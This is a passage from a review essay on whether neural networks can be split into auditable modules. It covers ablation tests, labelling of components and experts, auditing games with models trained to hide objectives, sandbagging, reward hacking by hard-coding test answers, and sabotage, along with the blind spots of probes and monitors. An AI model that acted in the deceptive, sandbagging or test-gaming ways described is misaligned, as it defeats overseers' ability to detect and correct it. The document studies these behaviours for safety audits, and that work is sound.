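| Ablated part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
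|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Ablating the motion part reduced judgements of motion to chance and barely affected judgements of colour. Ablating everything outside the two parts lowered scores on both tasks by about 15 points. The two parts are largely separate from each other, but both depend on the rest of the network.

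### Why the language-model results are weaker

Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning separate in three language models, the largest being GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. They present this as an ablation result in the abstract, but their methods section describes retrieval tests for the language models, and they name tests of behaviour as a next step.

The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over each sentence and learned one block of directions for grammar and another for meaning. They then checked which sentences lay closest together in each block. In one test, the right answer was the only sentence with the same grammatical structure as a given sentence, placed among 70 paraphrases of it. With a linear map on GPT-2 XL, the meaning block succeeded 5% as often as the grammar block. In the reverse test, the grammar block succeeded 21% as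 often as the meaning block. When the researchers used groups of neurons instead, the two blocks did equally well.

This shows that information about grammar and meaning lies in different directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction found by simple regression accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The language-model result is only a promising place to look for parts until someone ablates the grammar block and shows that the model loses grammar while keeping meaning.

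### A contract for the parts of a classifier

Double dissociation does not test whether the parts can replace the whole. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test of that for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They make one part for each class by learning which of the classifier's units to keep, without changing its weights. Each part scores how well an input fits its class, and the highest score decides the answer. The parts must then meet a contract with three terms:

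- **Agreement.** The combined parts must give the same answer as the full model on at least 90% of inputs near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the input could change the answer.
- **Low overlap.** For any two parts, the units they share must make up at most half of all the units that either one uses.
- **Smaller parts.** Each part must leave out at least 30% of the model's units.

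The first term is stricter than a comparison of average accuracy because it focuses on inputs near a boundary. Most inputs are easy, so a damaged copy can get them right and still behave differently on the hard ones. Lee and colleagues treat an input as near a boundary if the gap between the model's two highest scores is among the smallest 20%. If the parts disagree with the model on a share $\varepsilon$ of boundary cases, and disagreements elsewhere make up at most a share $\delta$ of all inputs, total disagreement is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The contract limits only $\varepsilon$, so anyone who relies on the bound on total disagreement has to establish $\delta$ separately.

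The main trials used BERT-small, a small, old language model, on two text classification tasks, DBPedia (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). For comparison, Lee and colleagues included Wanda, an existing method for removing less important weights. Its results are in two of the rows below.

| Task and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned parts | 0.052 | 0.36 | Pass |
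| AG News, learned parts | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fail |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 0.010 | 0.99 | Fail |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 | Fail |

Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. Whenever Lee and colleagues changed the settings to improve agreement, the parts overlapped more. They conclude that language models divide more readily than vision models because language models keep the information about each class in fewer places. That may be right, but only two language tasks were tested, and one of them failed. The researchers suggest that AG News failed because each of its four parts had to cover more material, and acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways.

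#### Two results that look like passes

Agreement with the full model is not enough to show that the parts are separate. Wanda, applied to single weights, matched the full model on 99% of boundary cases, better than the learned parts did, but its 14 parts were nearly identical. An auditor who examined them one by one would be examining nearly the whole model each time.

The DBPedia pass contains the second misleading result. The part for a typical class disagreed with the full model on about 7% of boundary cases, but the part for the worst class disagreed on 51%. Total disagreement stayed low because the other parts' scores could outweigh that part's mistakes. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants the combined answer, but not to an auditor who intends to check each part and rely on the result, especially if the worst class is the one that matters for safety. An audit should set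 a limit on disagreement for every part as well as for the average.

The overlap limit is also less demanding than it appears. Each learned part kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and cover three quarters between them, which gives an overlap of one third. The largest overlap between the DBPedia parts is slightly worse, at 0.36, which means that about 53% of the units in either part also belong to the other. With 14 parts of half size, the average unit belongs to seven of them. The contract rules out near-copies, but it permits far more sharing than an auditor would want from modules. It also doesn't test whether the other parts still work when one is deleted. The smaller parts may be faster to verify, but passing the contract does not mean they are independent.

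### Connections between clusters

An auditor can also look at the wiring without running the model at all. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, sort the neurons on either side of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and measure how much of the total squared weight stays inside them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

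A value of 1 means that no connection crosses between clusters, and random clusters of equal size score about $1/k$. Ordinary models score poorly. A small image classifier reached 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, where chance is 0.25. Better groupings may exist, because there are far too many to try them all.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports a seemingly more optimistic result, that trained networks often cluster better than randomly initialised ones. The two findings are compatible, because training may produce some clustering and still leave most connections tangled. An auditor needs to know how tangled they are in absolute terms.

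A developer can raise the score by rewarding it in training. Golechha and colleagues minimise the usual prediction error minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clustering. After two passes through a Wikipedia dataset, Pythia-70m's score with four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97.

It is less clear what the change achieves. An earlier version of the work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), called the penalty an "enmeshment loss" and reported that the clusters of an image classifier learned disjoint circuits. The 2025 version's results are much less encouraging. One cluster in the image classifier was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in ordinary classifiers also specialised. In a version of Google's Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by topic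 with or without the penalty, and the clustered model performed worse.

The penalty did make circuits smaller. The circuits for recognising each class had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary image classifier than in the clustered one. The penalty applied to fewer than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so it must have changed how the rest of the network worked too. Smaller circuits would save an auditor effort even if they did not line up with the clusters.

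A high score is still weak evidence that a model has modules. The researchers chose the clusters arbitrarily, as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, so nothing tied a cluster to a subject. They also measured one matrix at a time. Clusters that are separate in one layer can mix in the next unless the developer aligns them across layers, and in a transformer the attention heads can mix them too. The auditor would have to ablate the clusters to find out what depends on them.

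### From small models to frontier models

The clearest double dissociations here come from networks of 256 neurons, and the only pass under the contract comes from a small classifier. Neither result shows whether functions separate more or less cleanly in larger models. A large model might have enough capacity to keep its functions separate, but it also has many more functions that could share parts.

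The tests also compare only two functions at a time. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to more than two. The part it finds for French when comparing French with arithmetic might differ from the part it finds when comparing French with chemistry. The invented model's auditor needs 20 parts that are each separate from all the others at once. A test of whether a dangerous capability is separate has to compare it with everything the developer wants to keep.

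It is also unclear how the contract would apply to a model that writes open-ended text. A classifier with 14 classes has a limited set of boundaries, while an assistant can give countless answers to the same request. An auditor could define a boundary between complying and refusing, but two models that agree about when to comply may still give very different instructions. Even for classifiers, the contract measures agreement on a sample of inputs, and an attacker would look for inputs where the models disagree.

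Researchers have also ablated parts of larger language models, but the results are not simply passes or failures. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes disabling experts in mixture-of-experts models and groups of neurons in dense ones. Scores on a clinical language test fell gradually as the damage increased, so whether a part seems necessary may depend on how much of it the auditor removes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the data used to train the study's classifier limited the effects of ablation, so a dissociation found on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

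Adversarially ablating the supposedly irrelevant parts, as in the VPD experiments, would also make the tests harder to pass. So would running the tests for longer, which gives weak influences between parts time to add up. The motion and colour trials lasted only 50 steps, and the collateral damage was about three or four points.

A practical next step would be to run a double dissociation test on EMO by switching off the experts for one subject, instead of keeping only those experts, and measuring the loss in that subject and in every other. This would show how separate the groups of experts are in a model far larger than any that Saha and colleagues used for ablations.

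## Working out what each part does

A component can pass every test of separateness without the auditor knowing what it does. *DECODE* (2026) describes people checking automatic labels for a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that some method has picked out. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The participant who found this judged the boundary arbitrary. A part like this doesn't fit under any of the entries on an auditor's checklist, such as "chemistry" or "deception".

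### How a component gets its label

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that a label should ideally cover both what makes a component active and what its activity then changes. To find the causes, researchers usually collect the texts on which the component is most active and look for what those texts share. To find the effects, they ablate the component or work out which next words it makes more likely.

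People easily find patterns in lists of texts, so a convincing label proves little by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate of the model's output. They saw a pattern in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A direction that plays no special part in the model can therefore get a plausible label.

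Labelling thousands of parts by hand would take too long, so researchers often use a language model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled hundreds of experts in three mixture-of-experts models this way. They measured an expert's activity on a token as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector, which is how far the expert moved the residual stream. For each expert, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the 20 texts with the highest peaks of activity and the words the expert promoted most at those peaks, and asked for a one-sentence label. They then had Gemini use the label to predict which of 20 new texts had activated the expert, as half of them had. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

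Sorting texts tests whether a label describes when an expert is active, but not whether the expert affects the output as the label implies. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels to write new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should act on the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 experts from OLMoE, a small open model. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in a layer on any token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

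### How many weights have a short description

A stricter test comes from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, which labels single weights. Here a label is a short piece of code that picks out the places in a text where the weight should matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim delete the weight everywhere, restore it only where the label applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. If $L_0$ is the intact model's prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ the error with the weight deleted and $L_f$ the error with the weight restored where label $f$ applies, then

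$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also restore the weight only where the label does not apply, which should repair very little. The label's score is

$$\min\bigl(\mathrm{recovery}(f),\; 1-\mathrm{recovery}(\text{not } f)\bigr).$$

To pass, a label must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. A random label would score at most about 0.5. One weight in a model trained on Python code had the label "the word is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight at those two words repaired all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

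The study's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse transformer have a single short description. The detailed results depend heavily on how much new text the label has to survive:

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the label | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
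| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights the researchers sampled. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, matching the results for one new sample. The last column is the most relevant to an audit, because a label that works on one batch of text and fails on the next would be a poor basis for a safety case. By that measure, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable label, even in the more readable of the two sparse models. Weights with large effects passed more often, at a rate of about a quarter in the sparse models.

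The true share of weights with a simple role may be higher. Changing the language model that wrote the labels moved the results by up to 30 percentage points, and the labels could refer only to nearby words. One weight helps determine when the Python model closes a string. Its best label scored −0.98 when the code could use only the current word and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier words. A weight that responded to any mention of a person would probably fail, because code that short can't detect mentions of people in general. The low figures for dense models also apply only to single weights, and larger parts may be easier to label, as most of the VPD pieces seemed to be.

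### How an accurate label can miss a dangerous use

Suppose that component 12 of the invented model has the label "names of chemicals", and that the label fits 9,999 of every 10,000 occasions on which the component is active. On the remaining one, the component supplies a step in making a nerve agent. If a share $p$ of uses are dangerous and the auditor examines $n$ uses at random, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous use is

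$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Herbst and colleagues use 30 texts on which the expert is active, 20 to write the label and ten to test it. An auditor who sampled 30 random uses of component 12 would have a 0.3% chance of seeing the dangerous use, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Choosing the strongest activations instead could lower the chance further, because the dangerous use might activate the component only weakly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) finds that labels often depend on which pattern happens to dominate the top examples, and recommends sampling from the whole range of activity.

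Ablation can still miss a part's rare uses if the auditor averages its effects over ordinary text. A label can pass the test for single weights while leaving a quarter of the weight's effect unexplained. A use that comes up once in 10,000 times might account for far less than a quarter, so a label could omit it and still pass.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a real model containing neurons with a second use that ordinary testing missed. CLIP, an image model, learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Further study revealed neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who had tested such a neuron only on photographs without writing would have labeled it accurately but failed to foresee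 the mistake. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

A label can also be too simple even when no rare inputs are involved. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that looked like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". They labelled its 20 most influential input weights separately. Six responded to speech verbs, but three others reduced the neuron's activity on verbs of thought, and seven responded to punctuation. These influences add up to one number, so nobody could have separated them by watching the neuron's activity.

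An auditor worried about nerve agents should therefore run every component on a large set of chemistry questions, including dangerous ones. That would make the rare use of component 12 common enough to find. But a trigger that nobody thinks of would stay hidden however many ordinary texts the auditor used.

### What experts specialise in

Correct labels help most when they match subjects on the auditor's checklist, and in an ordinary mixture of experts they often don't. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router sent them to. In the ordinary model, the groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". In EMO, which makes the tokens of a document share a pool of experts during training, the descriptions included "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections".

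Wang and colleagues then compared how the two models used their experts across 24 human-defined subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. An auditor who wanted to know which experts handle medicine would get a much clearer answer from EMO. However, these comparisons show which texts go to which experts, not what the experts compute.

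Herbst and colleagues think that experts in ordinary models specialize in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or simple word classes. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another completes the names of Iranian districts, and a third completes rules in role-playing games. These descriptions are easy to understand, but an auditor would need a great many of them to cover a subject such as biology. A harmful task could also draw on experts whose descriptions all sound harmless.

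Researchers looking for subject specialization may also be examining the wrong parts of the model. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed on texts about a given subject, then selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24%. About 6% would be expected by chance. The neurons for one subject were spread across experts that also served other subjects, although some experts held far more of them than others. An auditor who labels whole experts could therefore miss a fairly consistent set of neurons located in several experts.

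Which neurons ranked highest also depended on the form of the question. On average, two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67% of their top neurons and two samples of questions that required written answers shared 61%, but one sample of each kind shared only 35%. A set of multiple-choice questions about pathogens may therefore identify different neurons from those that matter when a user asks for written instructions.

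Labels might also go out of date when further training turns a model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons barely changed between successive checkpoints at this stage, with median correlations of at least 0.997. This is reassuring for ordinary subjects like those they measured, such as mathematics and medicine. A commenter on the VPD work by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues raised a harder case, in which parts involved in deception might matter on only one token in 10,000 of the original training text but become much more active if later training made the model deceptive.

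### Do capable models share human concepts?

The groups that formed in EMO resemble subjects people would recognize, even though nobody chose them in advance. Some researchers expect such resemblance to be typical. According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the world has a structure that makes certain concepts useful to any capable learner, so advanced AI systems should arrive at roughly the concepts people use. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* explains that, if the hypothesis is true, there is no fundamental barrier to interpreting even a superintelligence.

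The best-known evidence from existing models concerns a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested this claim. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the size of a model can inflate measures of similarity. Once the researchers corrected for this, overall similarity largely stopped rising with size, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both place arsenic near cyanide but disagree about how far either is from water.

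This is modest support for the hypothesis, and other results weaken it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity measure). Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the shared architecture. All these studies also compare models with one another, and two models could share a concept that people lack.

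The opposing view is that a model's natural parts may be alien. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth, a leading proponent of natural abstractions, sketches an extreme version where nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the system's own. Sharkey and colleagues give a milder example from a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. People would add the numbers and carry, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards. Mathematicians have known about Fourier transforms for two centuries, so the method was unexpected but understandable. It is much better evidence that models may work in strange ways than that people could never follow them.

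#### "Deception" may not name one thing

A familiar word such as "deception" can also refer to something that isn't a single part of a model. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception by language models into fabricating claims, leaving out relevant facts, and saying true things in a misleading way. A model might use a different mechanism for each. The behaviour may also come from a mechanism other than the one an observer assumes, as Shkolnikov found in experiments with guessing games and simulated stock trading (*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, 2026).

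Tests of lie detectors have given conflicting results. *Rift* (2026) describes a detector trained on the internal activity of one family of models that also recognised deception in two others. Similar detectors worked across several languages and different ways of eliciting a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version of a published detector for Llama 3.3 70B failed badly on one of a benchmark's seven sets of lies. Given a random lie and a random honest answer from that set, it ranked the lie as more deceptive only 14.8% of the time, while guessing would do so half the time.

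Both results could be right if many lies share a signal and some don't. The exceptions matter more to an auditor, because the claim "This model has no deception module" covers every kind of deception, and a detector that works on six kinds out of seven would not support it. The auditor would do better to list particular behaviours, such as denying knowledge that the model has, and look for the parts that produce each one.

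### What to do with parts that have no name

Auditors might be able to learn alien concepts. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for directions that corresponded to its plans. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI program. They turned each concept into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, who tried one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set.

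| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance and then retreated. The advance left a weakness that would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Another grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept about valuing space over material. That grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

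The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. The percentages imply 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the fourth player's gain amounts to a single puzzle. There was no comparison with practice alone because all four players studied the solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They had also removed the concepts they could not teach to another program, so the results are weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

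This approach would be slow for an auditor, and the findings would be hard to explain. It took some of the world's best chess players to learn a few concepts, and they learned from examples rather than definitions. A reviewer of the safety case would have to learn the concepts the same way or trust someone who had. Schut and colleagues could also count AlphaZero's move as correct, whereas a concept in a model that designs proteins might have no such clear standard.

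The auditor can instead describe what a part does without naming it. For component 14 of the invented model, the auditor might record that ablating it changes no answer to 5,000 questions about pathogens, and that it never makes a dangerous answer more likely on any of them. This works even for a part that responds to an arbitrary set of words, but the auditor loses much of the power to predict behaviour on new inputs. Gao and colleagues could predict that long lists would cause their model to make mistakes because they understood how it counted brackets. They could not have predicted this from a record of its answers on short lists.

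Developers can also decide a part's subject before training by choosing its data, as in gradient routing. They then know what each part was meant to learn without interpreting it afterwards. Wang and colleagues object that labelling all the training data by subject is difficult, that the labels are often ambiguous and reflect human biases, and that fixed subjects make it harder to apply the model to new ones. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a narrow subject such as virology, where experts could identify most of the relevant documents. They are much greater for deception, which a model could learn from novels, news reports and its own training rewards. Choosing the data determines only what a part is supposed to learn, so the auditor would still have to test what it does.

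## Using the parts in an audit

Auditors have limited time and access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated testing exercise in which three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five language models, or 32 per model. An auditor could use a reliable list of a model's parts to decide where to look first, search for hidden behaviour, watch a sensitive module while the model works, and check only what changed after an update. All of these uses require access to the model's internal activity, so an auditor who can only chat with the model would depend on the developer to take the measurements. The closest evidence on these uses comes from ordinary models, which nobody has divided into tested modules.

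### Deciding where to look first

Suppose that one of the invented model's 20 components causes a hidden problem, and that each hour spent on that component has a 5% chance of exposing it. If the auditor gives component $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being the culprit and spends $t_i$ hours on it, the chance of finding the problem is

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i\,\bigl(1-0.95^{\,t_i}\bigr).$$

An auditor who knows nothing about the 20 components and divides 160 hours evenly among them has a 34% chance of success. If the labels correctly give an 80% probability that the target is in one of three components, devoting 40 hours to each of those and dividing the last 40 among the other 17 raises the chance to 72%. But if the labels are worthless and the three are no likelier than the rest, the same plan has a 23% chance of success, which is worse than dividing the hours evenly.

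The labels therefore have to be right about which components could cause the problem, including those that would do so only rarely. A mistake would be hard to notice because the audit would end without finding anything. To check for such mistakes, the auditor can reserve some hours for components chosen at random, or practise on a copy of the model in which the developer has planted a known fault.

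Researchers call this kind of practice an auditing game. In the best-known one, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, the target was a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it did so. An auditor wins by discovering that the odd behaviours all exploit known errors in reward models. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

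Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same game to AI agents. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with access to everything mostly searched data from the later stages of training, which was the wrong place to look.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Supporters of modularity expect it to make the search for hidden behaviour systematic, because the auditor could go through the components one by one. This works only if the behaviour sits in a component whose label or effects would make an auditor suspicious. Whenever questioning turns up odd behaviour, the auditor can ablate the component that supposedly causes it. If the behaviour continues, the list of components is wrong or incomplete.

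Even accurate labels may not reveal what connects several behaviours. Some of the agents had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. They used it to find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but found none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

Agents had done better with such a tool in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won the game 13% of the time and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the autoencoder they used was trained on the same documents that gave the model its objective, and agents failed when given an autoencoder trained without those documents. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

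A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, did help without those documents. One copy of the model describes a vector of internal activity in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt vector accurate. The tool was useful when the researchers applied it just before the model's midpoint. When they applied it two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who examined only the later components might have missed the objective.

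#### Reading internals compared with asking questions

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover many more cases:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour.
- Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.
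- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used odd behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

The table adds the results of the auditing game without training data, which come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

| Test | Without reading internals | With tools for reading internals |
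|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, no training data | Under 3% success | 12–15% with natural language autoencoders, under 3% with other tools |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best prompting tool | On average 7 points better than chat on the easiest models, about 4 points worse on those with the strongest training against confession |
| Zhong and colleagues | As good as any tool when models explained themselves truthfully | Otherwise 3–5 points better with gradient methods, no reliable gain from the rest |
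| Karvonen and colleagues | Transcript alone | No gain from any of three tools |

Tools for reading internals sometimes helped, but better questioning usually helped more. The best prompting tool in AuditBench had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. The autoencoder had one clear success, with a model biased against AI regulation. The investigator found that bias in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and in 8 with the help of features about regulation. With either of two prompting tools, it found the bias in 15.

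A relevant feature did not always lead the investigator to the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An auditor with a component labelled "programming contests" could easily miss the same kind of problem.

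Zhong and colleagues suggest that the results were weak because most of the tools mainly showed what information the model had represented, while the gradient methods measured which information would change the decision. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions from a natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

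Modules could improve on present tools here. Karvonen and colleagues let their agents read the model's activity but not change it. An auditor with well-separated modules could ablate each one and observe the effect. A list of what each component changes should therefore be more useful than a list of what activates it, though none of these benchmarks tested the first kind of list.

The benchmarks may also overstate how well questioning works. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors without access to internals did much better on test models that more often put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). A model that had learned to conceal a goal might reveal far less. But reading internals did not solve that problem in AuditBench, where nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on the hardest group of models and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

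#### What a clean search is worth

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. Nanda rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that interpretability can hardly support a claim that deception is absent. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

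Auditing games make it possible to put rough numbers on this argument. Suppose that an auditor begins with a probability $p$ that the invented model has a hidden objective, and that the method finds a share $d$ of such objectives without false alarms. After a clean audit, the probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 42% (the pooled agents' success rate), a clean audit lowers the probability only to 6%. A method that found 90% would lower it to about 1%. Modules could raise $d$ by ensuring that the auditor checks everything on the list, but they would not help find behaviours missing from it. The calculation also assumes that real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, since narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's activity.

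One commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the understood part of the model, to exclude any deception in the rest. Nanda replied that even 99.9% understanding might consist of a long list of small rules that make sense individually but combine in unexpected ways.

Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability, because it may make different mistakes from questioning the model. Two methods that each find half the hidden problems would together find three quarters if their misses were independent, but only half if they missed the same ones. This seems a better reason to look inside models than the hope of proving that a model has no hidden problems.

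Current methods can rule out some crude problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a model that does.

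### Watching a sensitive module

If component 7 of the invented model holds its knowledge of pathogens, the developer could record when that component is active and review the tasks that activate it. This is easy in a mixture of experts, where the developer only has to record the router's choices. The record shows for certain when an expert did not contribute, but it can't rule out that the rest of the model contributed knowledge of pathogens.

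The monitor works only if the decomposition puts all of the sensitive knowledge in component 7 and little else. If harmless biology also activates component 7, the false alarms will soon become obvious. Suppose that 10 of every million tasks are attempts at misuse, and that component 7 is active on all of them and on 1% of the others. The monitor would raise about 10,010 alarms, of which only 10 would be real. If component 7 stays inactive on a dangerous task, however, the monitor raises no alarm. To look for such errors, the auditor can switch off component 7 in a copy of the model and repeat known dangerous tasks. The monitor could miss any task that the copy still completes.

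*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post advocating this training method, proposes partly ablating the sensitive module to see how its knowledge affects the model's answers. It argues that once a designated module holds the dangerous knowledge, training puts little pressure on the model to duplicate it elsewhere. A commenter objected that the training signal passing back through that module would teach earlier layers the same material. If so, a monitor on the module would miss whatever those layers had learned.

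Existing monitors use probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to obtain a reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The exercise by Taylor and colleagues shows how probes can mislead. Two of the five models were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on tests than they could. Probes for deception correctly raised suspicion about one of these on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the opposing team had added, such as double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, so they worked mostly from transcripts and prompting. They classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended a sandbagging model as the only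 one safe to release.

A module monitor could record the router's choices for every token, which would be an advantage over natural language autoencoders. These generate hundreds of tokens for every vector they describe, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each response. In one evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the sampled descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than reading the text did. A sample that small would also usually miss a module that was active on only a few tokens of a long response.

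### What internal analysis has added before release

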